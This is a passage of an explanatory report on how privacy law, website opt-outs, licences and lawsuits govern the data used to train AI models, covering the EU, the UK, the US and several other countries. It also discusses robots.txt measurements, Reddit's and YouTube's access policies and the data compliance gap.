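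### The Irish statement on private messages

The companies that dropped their plans to train on private messages did so after weeks of talks with the Irish regulator, which announced the outcome on 4 December 2026. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), the regulator calls such training a serious intrusion that doesn't comply with the GDPR, and threatens further action if necessary.

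This goes further than anything it had announced about Meta's public posts, where it negotiated safeguards and let the training begin. Here it rejected the training itself, and the statement mentions no exception for users who agree.

But it is a short announcement, not a formal decision. The regulator named no companies, so the public can't tell which products the commitments cover. According to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*, the regulator leads in the EU for Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI, among others, but that doesn't show which of them had such plans. The regulator also didn't publish the legal reasoning, the commitments or a way to check them. It spoke only about EU law, so a company might keep its promise in Europe and train on private messages elsewhere.

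It is also unclear how far the promise extends after an agent opens an inbox. Suppose the patient emails a friend about her Crohn's disease, and the friend has connected her mailbox to an assistant. If the company copied the email into a training set, it would plainly break the promise. If the friend pasted the email into an ordinary chat, the company might argue that the friend had supplied the text herself. If the assistant quoted the email in a reply, the text would be in both the mailbox and the chat. Companies will need to settle such cases, because chats about messages often quote them.

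Other sensitive data has weaker protection. The regulator told the companies they may not train on special category data, such as health information from a connected app, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use it, but talks continue.

### People who only wrote to an agent's user

The regulator ended by reminding people that they can opt out of AI training. The patient in this example has no practical way to do that, because her friend has the account and gets the notices and settings. She could object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but she would first have to know that her friend uses an agent and which company runs it. The company would then have to find her words in someone else's mailbox, where she may appear only by her first name.

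She is in a weaker position than the brother whose operation appeared on Facebook. The Cologne court could overlook that he had no say because the post was already public and the added harm seemed small. Her email was private, so if a model memorised it, a stranger could learn something for the first time. The court's answer on health data doesn't help the company much either, because it lets the company wait until the person asks for removal, and the patient has no reason to ask. A developer would also struggle to call health data in mailboxes unexpected, since people often write to friends and relatives about their illnesses.

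The friend's consent would not solve this, because she can only agree for herself. A developer could easily separate the messages by sender and train only on hers, but they would still reveal the diagnosis, because she replies to what the patient told her ("so sorry the Crohn's is back, is the new drug any better?").

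## Privacy rules for AI training outside the European Union

In September 2024, Australian senators asked Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, whether the company had trained its AI on Australians' public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. She confirmed that it had, except for posts people had made private. Australians had no form for objecting. Claybaugh explained that Meta had offered one in Europe because of the law there.

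A developer can therefore save a lot of work by using data from countries with looser rules. The saving is usually largest for public posts and smaller for sensitive data. The table gives the main rule in seven other countries.

| Country | Public web data | A company's own users' data | Sensitive data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | State privacy laws mostly exempt it | Allowed if the company keeps its promises; some state opt-outs | Separate laws for hospitals, children and biometrics; stricter state rules, mostly not for public data |
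| United Kingdom | Legitimate interest test | The same test, with notice and a right to object | Needs a listed exception, and none fits training well |
| China | Allowed within a "reasonable scope" unless the person refuses | Usually consent | Separate consent |
| Japan | Allowed for a purpose the company has published | Allowed for a purpose the company has published | Consent, unless the person or the press made it public |
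| South Korea | Legitimate interest, which must clearly outweigh the person's rights | Consent, or a use closely related to the service | Separate consent |
| India | Exempt if the person published it | Consent, from May 2027 | No separate category |
| Brazil | Legitimate interest, with notice | Legitimate interest, with notice and an opt-out | Legitimate interest is not enough |

### The United States

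The US Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as hospital and insurer records and data that online services collect from children under 13. About 20 states have general privacy laws, which typically exempt public information.

California's broad exemption covers information that a business reasonably believes a person made available to the general public. It also covers information published by someone the person told, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. A developer could therefore argue that in California a woman can make her brother's health data public on his behalf by posting about it, which the Cologne court held she can't do.

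The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also acted against Zoom over its encryption claims, fills part of the gap. Since 2019 it has required several companies to delete models or algorithms as well as data:

- Everalbum, a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the pictures and the models it had built with them.
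- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data through a diet app for children without proper parental consent. In 2022 it agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, and paid $1.5 million.
- The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2023 it agreed to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them.

The EDPB lists erasing a model as an extreme remedy. The FTC has already used it, but on small, specialised systems. Destroying a chatbot that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would be a much harder decision, especially if the unlawful data were a tiny part of the training set.

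The FTC's power also depends on how a company treated its customers. The agency can act if a company trains on chats after promising not to, and in February 2024 it warned that quietly changing the terms to allow training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. A developer that scrapes forum posts has usually made no promises to the people who wrote them.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, so a developer who moves there faces largely the same written rules. The UK regulator considers legitimate interest the likely legal ground for scraping, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*. It also expects evidence that other ways of getting the data wouldn't work. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response* reports that respondents to the regulator's consultation pointed to alternatives, such as licensing data that someone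 else had collected directly from individuals.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose key provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, does not create a general permission for AI training. It lists a few "recognised" interests that need no balancing test, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, but training a model isn't among them. The Act also makes clear that commercial research can count as scientific research, which eases some other duties. The regulator has been drafting guidance on these research provisions (Privacy Laws & Business, 2026). A developer might try to use them, but it would have to show that its project is really scientific and would still need a legal ground.

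The Act also strengthens the regulator, which can now demand technical reports on models and summon witnesses (Hersey, 2026, *UK data watchdog to use new powers*). On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), though many people still use the old name.

Eight days later the regulator published the results of its work with the largest developers. It had chosen 11 companies in 2025 based on their UK market share, their risk of breaking the rules and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten have changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The regulator paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot.

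The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The regulator says it is monitoring progress (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). None of these changes would by itself stop a company from scraping.

The regulator also conceded that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK law, and it has raised the problem with the government (Stan 2026, *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*). Sensitive data is one likely reason. Jameson's *Mind the gap* explains that broad collection is likely to pick up some health or political data, and that none of the listed exceptions for such data fits model training neatly. So the regulator is negotiating improvements to a practice that it isn't sure the law permits. Developers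 can work under this arrangement, but a court could overturn it.

### China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, has no general equivalent of legitimate interest. A company needs consent or another ground from a fixed list. One ground allows use, within a "reasonable scope", of information that people have published themselves or that others have lawfully published. If the use would significantly affect someone, the company must get that person's consent. The law doesn't specify whether training a chatbot falls within the reasonable scope.

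China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require developers to take training data from lawful sources and to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. A 2024 technical standard adds that users must be able to stop a service from training on what they type, through a setting they can reach within four clicks. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a laboratory that trains a model without offering it there, though the privacy law still applies.

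Japan is more permissive. A company that collects ordinary personal data must publish its purpose, but doesn't need consent. Sensitive data normally requires consent, and in June 2023 the regulator warned OpenAI not to collect it without permission and to remove any it already had. Consent isn't needed if the person made the information public, so the patient's forum post about her Crohn's disease is easier to use in Japan than in Europe. In January 2026 the regulator proposed dropping some of the remaining consent requirements for data used only to produce statistics, a category meant to include some AI development.

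In a 2024 guide, South Korea's privacy regulator accepted legitimate interest as a ground for training on public data. The regulator had found national identity numbers in the public data that AI companies collected, and it arranged to send the companies the addresses of web pages that exposed such details so that they could avoid those pages. This is one of the more practical steps a regulator has taken, because a developer could hardly find all those pages alone.

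India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. It would not cover the patient's own forum posts, including her health details, but it would cover what she wrote about her brother. Companies will generally need consent to use other personal data once the Act's main duties begin in May 2027, under rules the government issued in November 2025.

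Brazil's law resembles the GDPR, and its regulator has enforced it faster than most. On 2 July 2024 the regulator ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts and set a daily fine for noncompliance. It lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make objecting easier. These safeguards are roughly the same as those Ireland obtained.

### When EU law reaches a developer abroad

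If a company has an office in the EU, the GDPR covers data processing connected with that office's activities, wherever the processing takes place. The EDPB (2019) gives the example of a Stockholm drug company that handles all its trial data in Singapore and remains fully covered.

Even a marketing office in Europe can bring a foreign company's data processing under the GDPR. In another of the board's examples, a Chinese online shop does all its processing in China, but its Berlin office advertises to Europeans. The advertising helps make the shop profitable, so the GDPR covers its processing of data on European sales. An AI company that trains in Texas and sells subscriptions through a Dublin office looks much like the shop. Regulators probably wouldn't accept the defense that pretraining serves customers everywhere and has no particular link to Dublin.

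A company outside the EU does not become subject to the GDPR just by hiring a European contractor. If a Mexican retailer with only Mexican customers pays a Spanish firm to process its data, the Spanish firm has duties under the GDPR but the retailer doesn't. The same would presumably apply to a Texan developer renting servers in Finland.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2018) explain two other ways the law can apply to companies with no EU office. Both concern people who are in the EU, whatever their nationality.

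- **Offering goods or services.** The company must intend to serve people in the EU. Prices in euros, advertising in France or delivery to Germany are signs of this. A website that Europeans merely happen to be able to open is not enough.
- **Monitoring behaviour.** The company tracks what people do within the EU. The EDPB doesn't treat all online collection as monitoring. It looks at the purpose, and especially at whether the company goes on to profile individuals.

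### A Texan developer and a French forum

Suppose a developer in Texas, with no office or staff in Europe, copies a public forum where French teachers discuss their work. The developer trains a model on the posts and sells it only to American schools. Because it offers nothing to people in France, the GDPR would apply only if the scraping counted as monitoring the teachers.

The developer would say that it wants to learn how French works, and doesn't care what any one teacher does. That is a good answer under the EDPB's guidelines, but a British case about Clearview AI makes it less safe. Clearview, an American company, scrapes pictures of faces from the web and sells police forces and other clients a database they can search by uploading a photo. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Britain's Upper Tribunal held that monitoring can consist of passive, automated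 collection and sorting, done so that somebody can profile people later. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) explains that the tribunal compared this with CCTV, which monitors from the moment it starts recording, even if no one ever looks at the footage.

A copy of the forum also holds years of posts under each nickname, which would let someone build a profile of a teacher. But Clearview organises its data so that clients can find a particular person, while a training set mixes everyone's text to teach a model general patterns. Copying the French forum is therefore a weaker case of monitoring. The ruling doesn't bind French courts, and in December 2025 Clearview won permission to challenge it in the Court of Appeal.

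If the developer opens its chatbot to French subscribers and charges in euros, the GDPR clearly covers those subscribers' chats. Whether it also covers the teachers' old posts depends on whether the scraping is "related to" the offer. That is arguable, because the developer built the chatbot partly from those posts. Ropes & Gray's *What the latest Clearview AI judgment tells us about behavioural monitoring* describes a 2021 English ruling on an American news site with only six European subscribers. The Court of Appeal held that articles about a man who wasn't suing as a subscriber were arguably related to the service those six received. The claimant needed only an arguable case to sue abroad, so the ruling supports applying the GDPR to the teachers' posts but doesn't settle the question. Regulators would have a further argument if the model had memorised some posts, because running it in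 France would then mean processing them again.

The EDPB's July 2026 guidelines on scraping don't address developers abroad, but Baker McKenzie expects European regulators to claim authority over foreign companies that target EU sites, particularly companies with any European affiliate.

Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million, but Privacy Company's *Extraterritorial enforcement of the GDPR in light of Clearview AI's recent fine* (2024) notes that such decisions are hard to enforce against a company outside the EU. Regulators have more power over a company that wants European customers. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) called the answer entirely unsatisfactory and on 30 January 2025 ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. It reasoned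 that DeepSeek plainly offered its service to Italian users, according to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026).

DeepSeek also had no EU office, so it had no lead regulator there. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) lists investigations in 12 other EU countries. Yet DeepSeek is among the ten companies that made or promised changes in Britain, which suggests that it will negotiate when it wants to stay in a market.

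A developer outside the EU can avoid most of the GDPR's practical effect by giving up European customers. If it later sells the model to a French company, that company should check whether the training was lawful, so the GDPR can still affect the developer through the buyer.

### Delayed launches and missing regions

Several companies have postponed products in Europe or left Europeans' data out of training. Their explanations vary in how well the evidence supports them.

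In the clearest cases, a regulator's objection is documented. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after Ireland's regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy, and launched it a month later. In August 2024 the same regulator took X to court, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts from the previous three months to train Grok. LinkedIn began training on the posts of members outside Europe in 2024 and added Europeans' posts about a year later.

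Meta's pause in training on user data is the best natural comparison, because it covered both Britain and the EU. Meta told British users in September 2024, after three months, that it was going ahead, but it waited nearly a year in the EU. The two laws are almost identical on this point, so the difference probably comes from how the regulators worked, including Ireland's decision to ask the EDPB for an opinion. Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, before the training began, and said it had not trained that version on EU users' data. The law therefore delayed Meta's use of the data, but Meta did not need the data to launch an assistant.

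Meta's other exclusion is harder to attribute to privacy law. In July 2024 it said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2 then denied those models to people and companies based there, though they could use products that others had built with them. OpenAI and Google were already offering Europeans models that could read images, so EU law didn't forbid such models in general. Meta may have faced a particular risk, since it had trained on its own users' pictures and couldn't recall a model once people had downloaded it. It may also have wanted to pressure European lawmakers. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these reasons mattered.

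Privacy law does not explain every delayed AI launch in Europe. Apple held back Apple Intelligence from EU iPhones in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Counting late launches would therefore exaggerate the GDPR's effect on AI, and some of the delays lasted only weeks. Leaving a region's data out of training could have a longer-lasting effect, but companies rarely publish enough about their training sets for outsiders to measure it.

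## Refusal by websites and platforms: robots.txt, terms and paid access

Website operators can refuse to let AI developers copy their pages even where privacy law would allow it. They can ask crawlers not to copy the pages, forbid copying in the terms of service, sell access, or set up barriers that crawlers can't easily get past. Many do several of these at once, but the four methods differ greatly in force.

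| Refusal | Usual form | Whom it binds | What a crawler risks by ignoring it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Robots.txt and newer opt-out signals | Nobody by itself, though EU copyright law can give it force | Bad publicity; in the EU, a copyright claim and a weaker case under the GDPR |
| Contract | Terms of service | Whoever accepts the terms | A lawsuit for breach, if a court finds that there was an agreement |
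| Price | Paid data interface or licence | The customer who signs | The customer can lose access. Anyone else has to scrape |
| Technical block | Login, CAPTCHA test, crawler filter, scrambled video stream | Any crawler that can't get past it | No data; in many countries, a claim for breaking a digital lock |

A price needs one of the other three behind it, because few companies will pay for pages they can copy freely without risk.

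### Robots.txt and newer signals

The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994. It is a text file at a fixed address on a website, and a cooperative crawler uses it like this:

1. It fetches the file before it requests any pages.
2. It looks for instructions addressed to its own name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI or CCBot for Common Crawl. If it finds none, it follows the instructions for all crawlers.
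3. It skips the pages that those instructions disallow.

The website's server doesn't enforce any of this. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites 2025 measurements by Kim and colleagues, who found that scrapers respect robots.txt only selectively.

Robots.txt also has gaps even when every crawler obeys it. A site that wants to stop particular AI companies has to name their crawlers, and many sites name only a few. Among sites that block AI crawlers by name, Lawenda found that 20% to 42%, depending on the country, listed those of a single company. Only 18% to 53% also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The others left their pages open to Common Crawl, so the companies they had blocked could still download copies from its archive. Changing robots.txt also doesn't remove pages that Common Crawl has already collected.

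Newer signals let a website refuse a particular use of its content, such as AI training, instead of blocking a particular crawler. Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. A site can add a line containing `ai-train=no` to robots.txt to refuse AI training by every developer. An older alternative, the TDM Reservation Protocol, is rarely used. Lawenda found its opt-out file on between 1 and 173 domains per country.

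In the EU these signals can have legal force. A 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use, for example by machine-readable means. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Courts haven't agreed on which signals count. An Amsterdam court ruled that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient, while a Budapest appeal court accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, and had not ruled by October.

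American law has no equivalent reservation. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had bypassed a technical access control by ignoring robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

### How many sites opt out

In October 2026 Lawenda, who works at a supercomputing centre in Poznań, crawled the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out of AI training. The share ranged from 0.70% of German domains to 3.82% of Czech ones.

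These figures look very small compared with those in the best-known earlier audit, *Consent in Crisis* by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024). It examined the domains in three widely used training datasets and found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. Lawenda also cites Fletcher's counts for leading news sites and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's counts for popular sites in Chrome browser data.

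| Sites examined | Share refusing | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top news sites in ten countries, end of 2023 | 48% blocked OpenAI | Fletcher |
| 2,000 largest domains in three training datasets | 26.5% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Random sample of domains in the same datasets | 3.4% | Longpre and colleagues |
| One million most popular sites | 10.6% blocked GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
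| German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular | 31.3% | Lawenda |
| All German sites on the Common Crawl list | 0.70% | Lawenda |
| Random sample of registered Slovak domains | 4.30% | Lawenda |

Most of the variation comes from which sites are counted. In the five countries Lawenda studied, popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. The most popular German group has only 131 sites, but its opt-out rate of 31.3% is close to what Longpre and colleagues found for their largest domains.

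The share of sites that opt out is also a poor measure of how much text is missing. Suppose a country has ten large sites of 10,000 pages each and 990 small ones of ten pages each. If three of the large sites and 20 of the small ones opt out, the opt-out rate is 2.3% of sites but 27% of pages. The share of pages matters more to a developer short of good text, and Longpre and colleagues came closer to measuring it. They estimated that within one year, restrictions had closed off at least 5% of all the text in C4, Google's cleaned web dataset, and at least 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources.

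Lawenda's method also undercounts opt-outs in two ways. First, Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely appears on a list made from its archive. Lawenda measured this with 10,000 domains drawn at random from the Slovak registry. The opt-out rate was 2.94% for sites on the Common Crawl list and 4.78% for sites missing from it, almost entirely because more of the missing sites blocked CCBot. Second, the method misses blocks inside a network such as Cloudflare's, because they don't appear in robots.txt.

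### Who makes the choice

EU law treats an opt-out as the rightholder's decision, but someone else often writes the robots.txt file that expresses it. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, writes the file for its Czech and Slovak customers. In August or September 2026 it began adding a line that permits search and refuses AI training. Owners can change the setting, but refusal is the default, and about 60% of the shops have the line. The line accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Lawenda calculates that without it the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

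He calls this "delegated consent", meaning that an intermediary sets a signal on behalf of its users. Platform and hosting defaults produced 15% to 78% of opt-outs across the five countries. Refusals cover 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when they are the default, but at most 2.1% when owners have to switch them on. The website builder Squarespace offers such a switch, and only 0.19% of sites built with it use the switch.

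AI assistants' defaults usually favour collecting data, but Shoptet's favours the site owner. Some shop owners may be glad that Shoptet refused on their behalf, while others may want their shops to appear in AI models' training data. Lawenda didn't survey owners, and their preferences can't be determined from the data.

It is legally unsettled whether a preselected refusal counts as the rightholder's own. A forum's opt-out raises a similar problem, because the operator sets it but the users wrote the posts. On the Polish bowel-disease forum, a robots.txt refusal would strengthen ania82's position under the GDPR, but she has no say in whether the operator adds one.

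### Terms of service and technical blocks

Terms of service can forbid things that robots.txt can't express, such as using posts commercially. Longpre and colleagues found that terms restricted crawling for about 45% of the text in C4. Lawenda looked only for explicit refusals of data mining or AI training and found them in the terms of fewer than one site in a thousand.

A contract binds only those who accept it, so a website's terms are hard to enforce when anyone can read its pages without an account. In January 2024 a federal court in California held that Meta's terms didn't stop Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public pages while logged out. Four months later X lost against the same company on different grounds. The court found that X's contract claims conflicted with the Copyright Act, according to Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright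 Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024). Social networks generally don't own their users' posts, and the court thought copyright law was usually the better way to settle disputes over scraping.

Requiring a login solves the problem of visitors who never agreed to a site's terms, because users must accept them to get in. It also hides the pages from search engines and casual readers, so many sites prefer to filter crawlers. Cloudflare, whose servers sit between visitors and its customers' websites, can compare a visitor's declared name, network address and behaviour with those of known crawlers, and return an error instead of the page if they match. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. It has also tested a system that quotes crawlers a price per page.

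A filter, unlike robots.txt, stops crawlers that don't cooperate, unless they disguise themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser to reach pages closed to it. Perplexity disputed this.

### Reddit's licences

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, has used all four kinds of refusal. Until 2023, developers could access its posts through a free data interface. Reddit then began charging heavy users of the interface, and thousands of its forums closed for days in protest.

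In February 2024, on the day it filed to go public, Reddit announced that Google would pay $60 million a year for its content (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). According to Fortune (2024), Reddit had by that spring signed licences worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. OpenAI signed a licence with Reddit in May, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of Reddit's largest shareholders.

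Neither Reddit nor OpenAI has disclosed what OpenAI pays. The usual figure of $70 million a year is an estimate. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI may pay Reddit $70M for licensing deal* took Reddit's statement that AI licences brought in about 10% of its revenue, or $130 million, and subtracted Google's $60 million. If "about 10%" meant anything from 9% to 11%, the same calculation would give $57 million to $83 million, and less if Reddit had other paying licensees. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* gives $60 million each for Google and OpenAI.

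Licensing is a small and shrinking part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from everything else, including licensing (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Licensing therefore made up at most about 5% of revenue.

Investors care more about Reddit's AI licences than their share of its revenue suggests. Its licence with Google was close to expiring in July 2026 when the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed ending Google's access for AI training. Reddit's shares fell 9% that day (Quartz (2026)). On 30 July Reddit presented its results without announcing a new licence, and the next day the shares fell 21%, their largest one-day fall ever. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall to the missing deals, though analysts were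 also worried about Reddit's falling traffic from Google's search engine.

When a chatbot answers from Reddit posts, the reader may never visit Reddit or see an advertisement there, so Reddit's executives want its next licences to have chatbots name Reddit as the source and send readers to the site. Reddit has also sought prices that vary with use, according to Sherwood News.

### Reddit's lawsuits

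Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots copied posts to train Claude and visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic had said they were blocked. The suit's five claims include breach of contract and unfair competition, but not copyright infringement. Reddit's users own what they write and give Reddit a non-exclusive licence, which generally doesn't allow it to sue over copying. Copyright claims are also harder to prove, according to an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

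Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was a copyright dispute. US copyright law displaces a state-law claim if the claim protects copyrightable material and the right it asserts is equivalent to copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's posts were copyrightable material, but that each claim involved something beyond copyright, such as restrictions on how visitors may access the site or a duty to protect users' privacy. She sent the case back to state court.

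The judge was deciding only which court should hear Reddit's scraping claims against Anthropic, and any doubt counted against keeping the case in federal court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that her order nevertheless reads as if Reddit had already proved its case. It describes Anthropic as bound by Reddit's user agreement, but such statements rest on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer on the merits. Anthropic can presumably still argue in state court, as Bright Data did against X, that copyright law overrides the contract.

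Reddit's second suit, filed in New York in October 2025, accuses SerpApi and other scraping companies of copying its posts from Google's search results, rather than from Reddit itself, and supplying them to Perplexity. As evidence, Reddit says it published a test post that only Google's search crawler could see, and that Perplexity's service reproduced the post's contents within hours. By early August 2026 the judge had largely declined to dismiss the case (Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*), and it is continuing.

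Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) opposes the suit. The concern in its title has some basis, because the scrapers allegedly evaded a barrier that belonged to Google rather than Reddit. If Reddit wins, a website might be able to control copies of its users' posts that another company displays publicly.

### YouTube and the European Commission

Reddit will sell its data to competing AI developers, but YouTube belongs to Google, which develops its own AI models. YouTube's terms forbid automated access without permission, except by public search engines, and forbid downloading videos unless YouTube allows it. They also give YouTube, and therefore Google, a broad licence to use whatever people upload. Google has confirmed that it trains its models on some YouTube videos.

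YouTube backs its terms with a technical measure. The address of a video stream contains a scrambled signature, which code in the web page unscrambles so that the browser can play the video. Downloading programs imitate that step. Whether the scrambling counts as a technical protection measure is debatable, since every viewer's browser receives the code, but a Hamburg court treated it as one in 2023.

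These restrictions haven't reliably kept rivals out. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. According to the newspaper, some Google employees knew but didn't intervene because Google had also trained on transcripts. Since December 2024, YouTube has let creators permit training by outside companies. The setting is off by default and doesn't lift YouTube's ban on scraping.

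The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google abuses its dominant position by requiring YouTube creators to allow AI training on their videos, without payment, as a condition of uploading, while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from using the same videos. It is also looking at publishers who can't keep their pages out of Google's AI-generated search answers without risking their place in ordinary search results. Opening an investigation doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

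Google can reasonably answer that it pays to host the videos and that competition law seldom forces a company to share what it has built. The case against Google is stronger when it comes to creators' choices. A creator who is willing to license her cooking videos to a French start-up can tick YouTube's box to allow this, but the start-up still needs Google's permission to collect them. She also can't stop Google from training on her videos unless she leaves YouTube.

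### Privacy or revenue

Reddit presents its refusals partly as protection for users. That argument has helped it in court, where Judge Thompson relied on the alleged interference with users' privacy (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). Reddit also says that it notifies its licensees when users delete posts and requires them to remove those posts.

Suppose the patient with Crohn's disease posts about her illness on Reddit and deletes the post a week later. A licensee would learn of the deletion and could drop the post before its next training run, whereas a scraper would probably keep it. The deletion would still come too late for any model already trained on the post. If she leaves the post up, Google and OpenAI can both use it under their licences, and she gets no share of the fee and has no say in the sale.

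Reddit was more direct about money in the filing for its share sale. 404 Media quotes the company's belief that it is "in the early stages of monetizing our user base", and reports that it planned to keep selling users' content for training. Since Reddit sells posts for training, the training is not its main objection. Its licences include privacy conditions, but payment decides who gets access.

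YouTube's restrictions do even less for privacy. If a family uploads a video of a child's birthday party, the ban on scraping may keep it out of other companies' models, but Google's terms let Google train on it.

### Researchers and archives

These refusals also shut out people who aren't building AI products. Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that social scientists relied on, lost its access in 2023. In June 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt to disallow every crawler, and Willison (2024) noted that Google had become the only search engine that still worked on the site. Google's crawler apparently received a different version of the file. Reddit denied that the exclusion of other search engines had anything to do with the Google licence, and said that some of them wouldn't promise not to use its content for AI.

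In August 2025 Reddit limited the Internet Archive, the non-profit behind the Wayback Machine, to archiving Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archived copies. Reddit's reason was plausible, since an open archive lets anyone get around a block on the original site. But the restriction also takes that record away from historians who want to know, for example, how patients talked about a new drug in 2025.

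EU law gives researchers more freedom than companies. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works they can lawfully access, even if a website signals an opt-out or its terms forbid mining. But this right doesn't help when a website's filter blocks university crawlers along with those of AI companies. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms, including YouTube, to give qualified researchers access to public data, though only for studying certain risks to society.

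Platforms could give access to archives that promise not to pass copies to AI developers. A university library could sign such a contract, but Common Crawl couldn't because its purpose is to give its archive to anyone who wants it.

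## What models fail to learn when data is withheld

Reddit can refuse data access to developers who don't pay, and WhatsApp's encryption prevents anyone outside a private chat from reading it. To measure how much worse a model performs without such text, researchers train one model with it and one without it, then compare their scores.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the difference the data compliance gap. They defined it for websites that opt out of AI crawling:

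gap = score with all the data − score with only the data whose owners have not opted out

The two models must have the same size, design and amount of training. If the model trained on all the pages answers 60% of chemistry questions correctly and the one trained without the opted-out pages answers 57%, the gap is three percentage points. A negative gap means the filtered model did better. Each gap applies to one test and one size of model, so a developer may find no gap in general knowledge and a clear one in medicine.

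The same subtraction would work for any withheld data that researchers have a copy of. Common Crawl copied many web pages before their owners refused permission, so websites are easy to study this way. Researchers have no comparable archive of private WhatsApp chats, so they can't train a model on them for comparison.

### Missing, diluted or out of date

What a model loses depends on how the data goes missing.

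| What happens to the data | Example | Likely effect on the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is absent | Encrypted chats | It sees only what participants repost elsewhere |
| It is thinned out | A newspaper blocks crawlers, but blogs reprint its articles | It keeps common facts and may lose rare ones |
| It is lower in quality | Medical journals refuse and wellness blogs don't | It reads as much about health, from worse sources |
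| It is out of date | A site starts blocking crawlers in 2023 | It knows the site's old pages but not the new ones |

When web pages are withheld, the chance that a fact disappears from the training data depends heavily on how many pages contain it. If 8% of all web pages disappeared at random, a fact found on one page would have an 8% chance of being lost, but a fact on three unrelated pages would have only a 0.05% chance. If 60% of the pages on a subject disappeared, the chance would be 60% for a fact on one page, 22% for a fact on three, and 0.6% for a fact on ten. In practice, refusals aren't random. Specialist facts often appear on only a few professional sites, which may all refuse access.

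### What a model can look up

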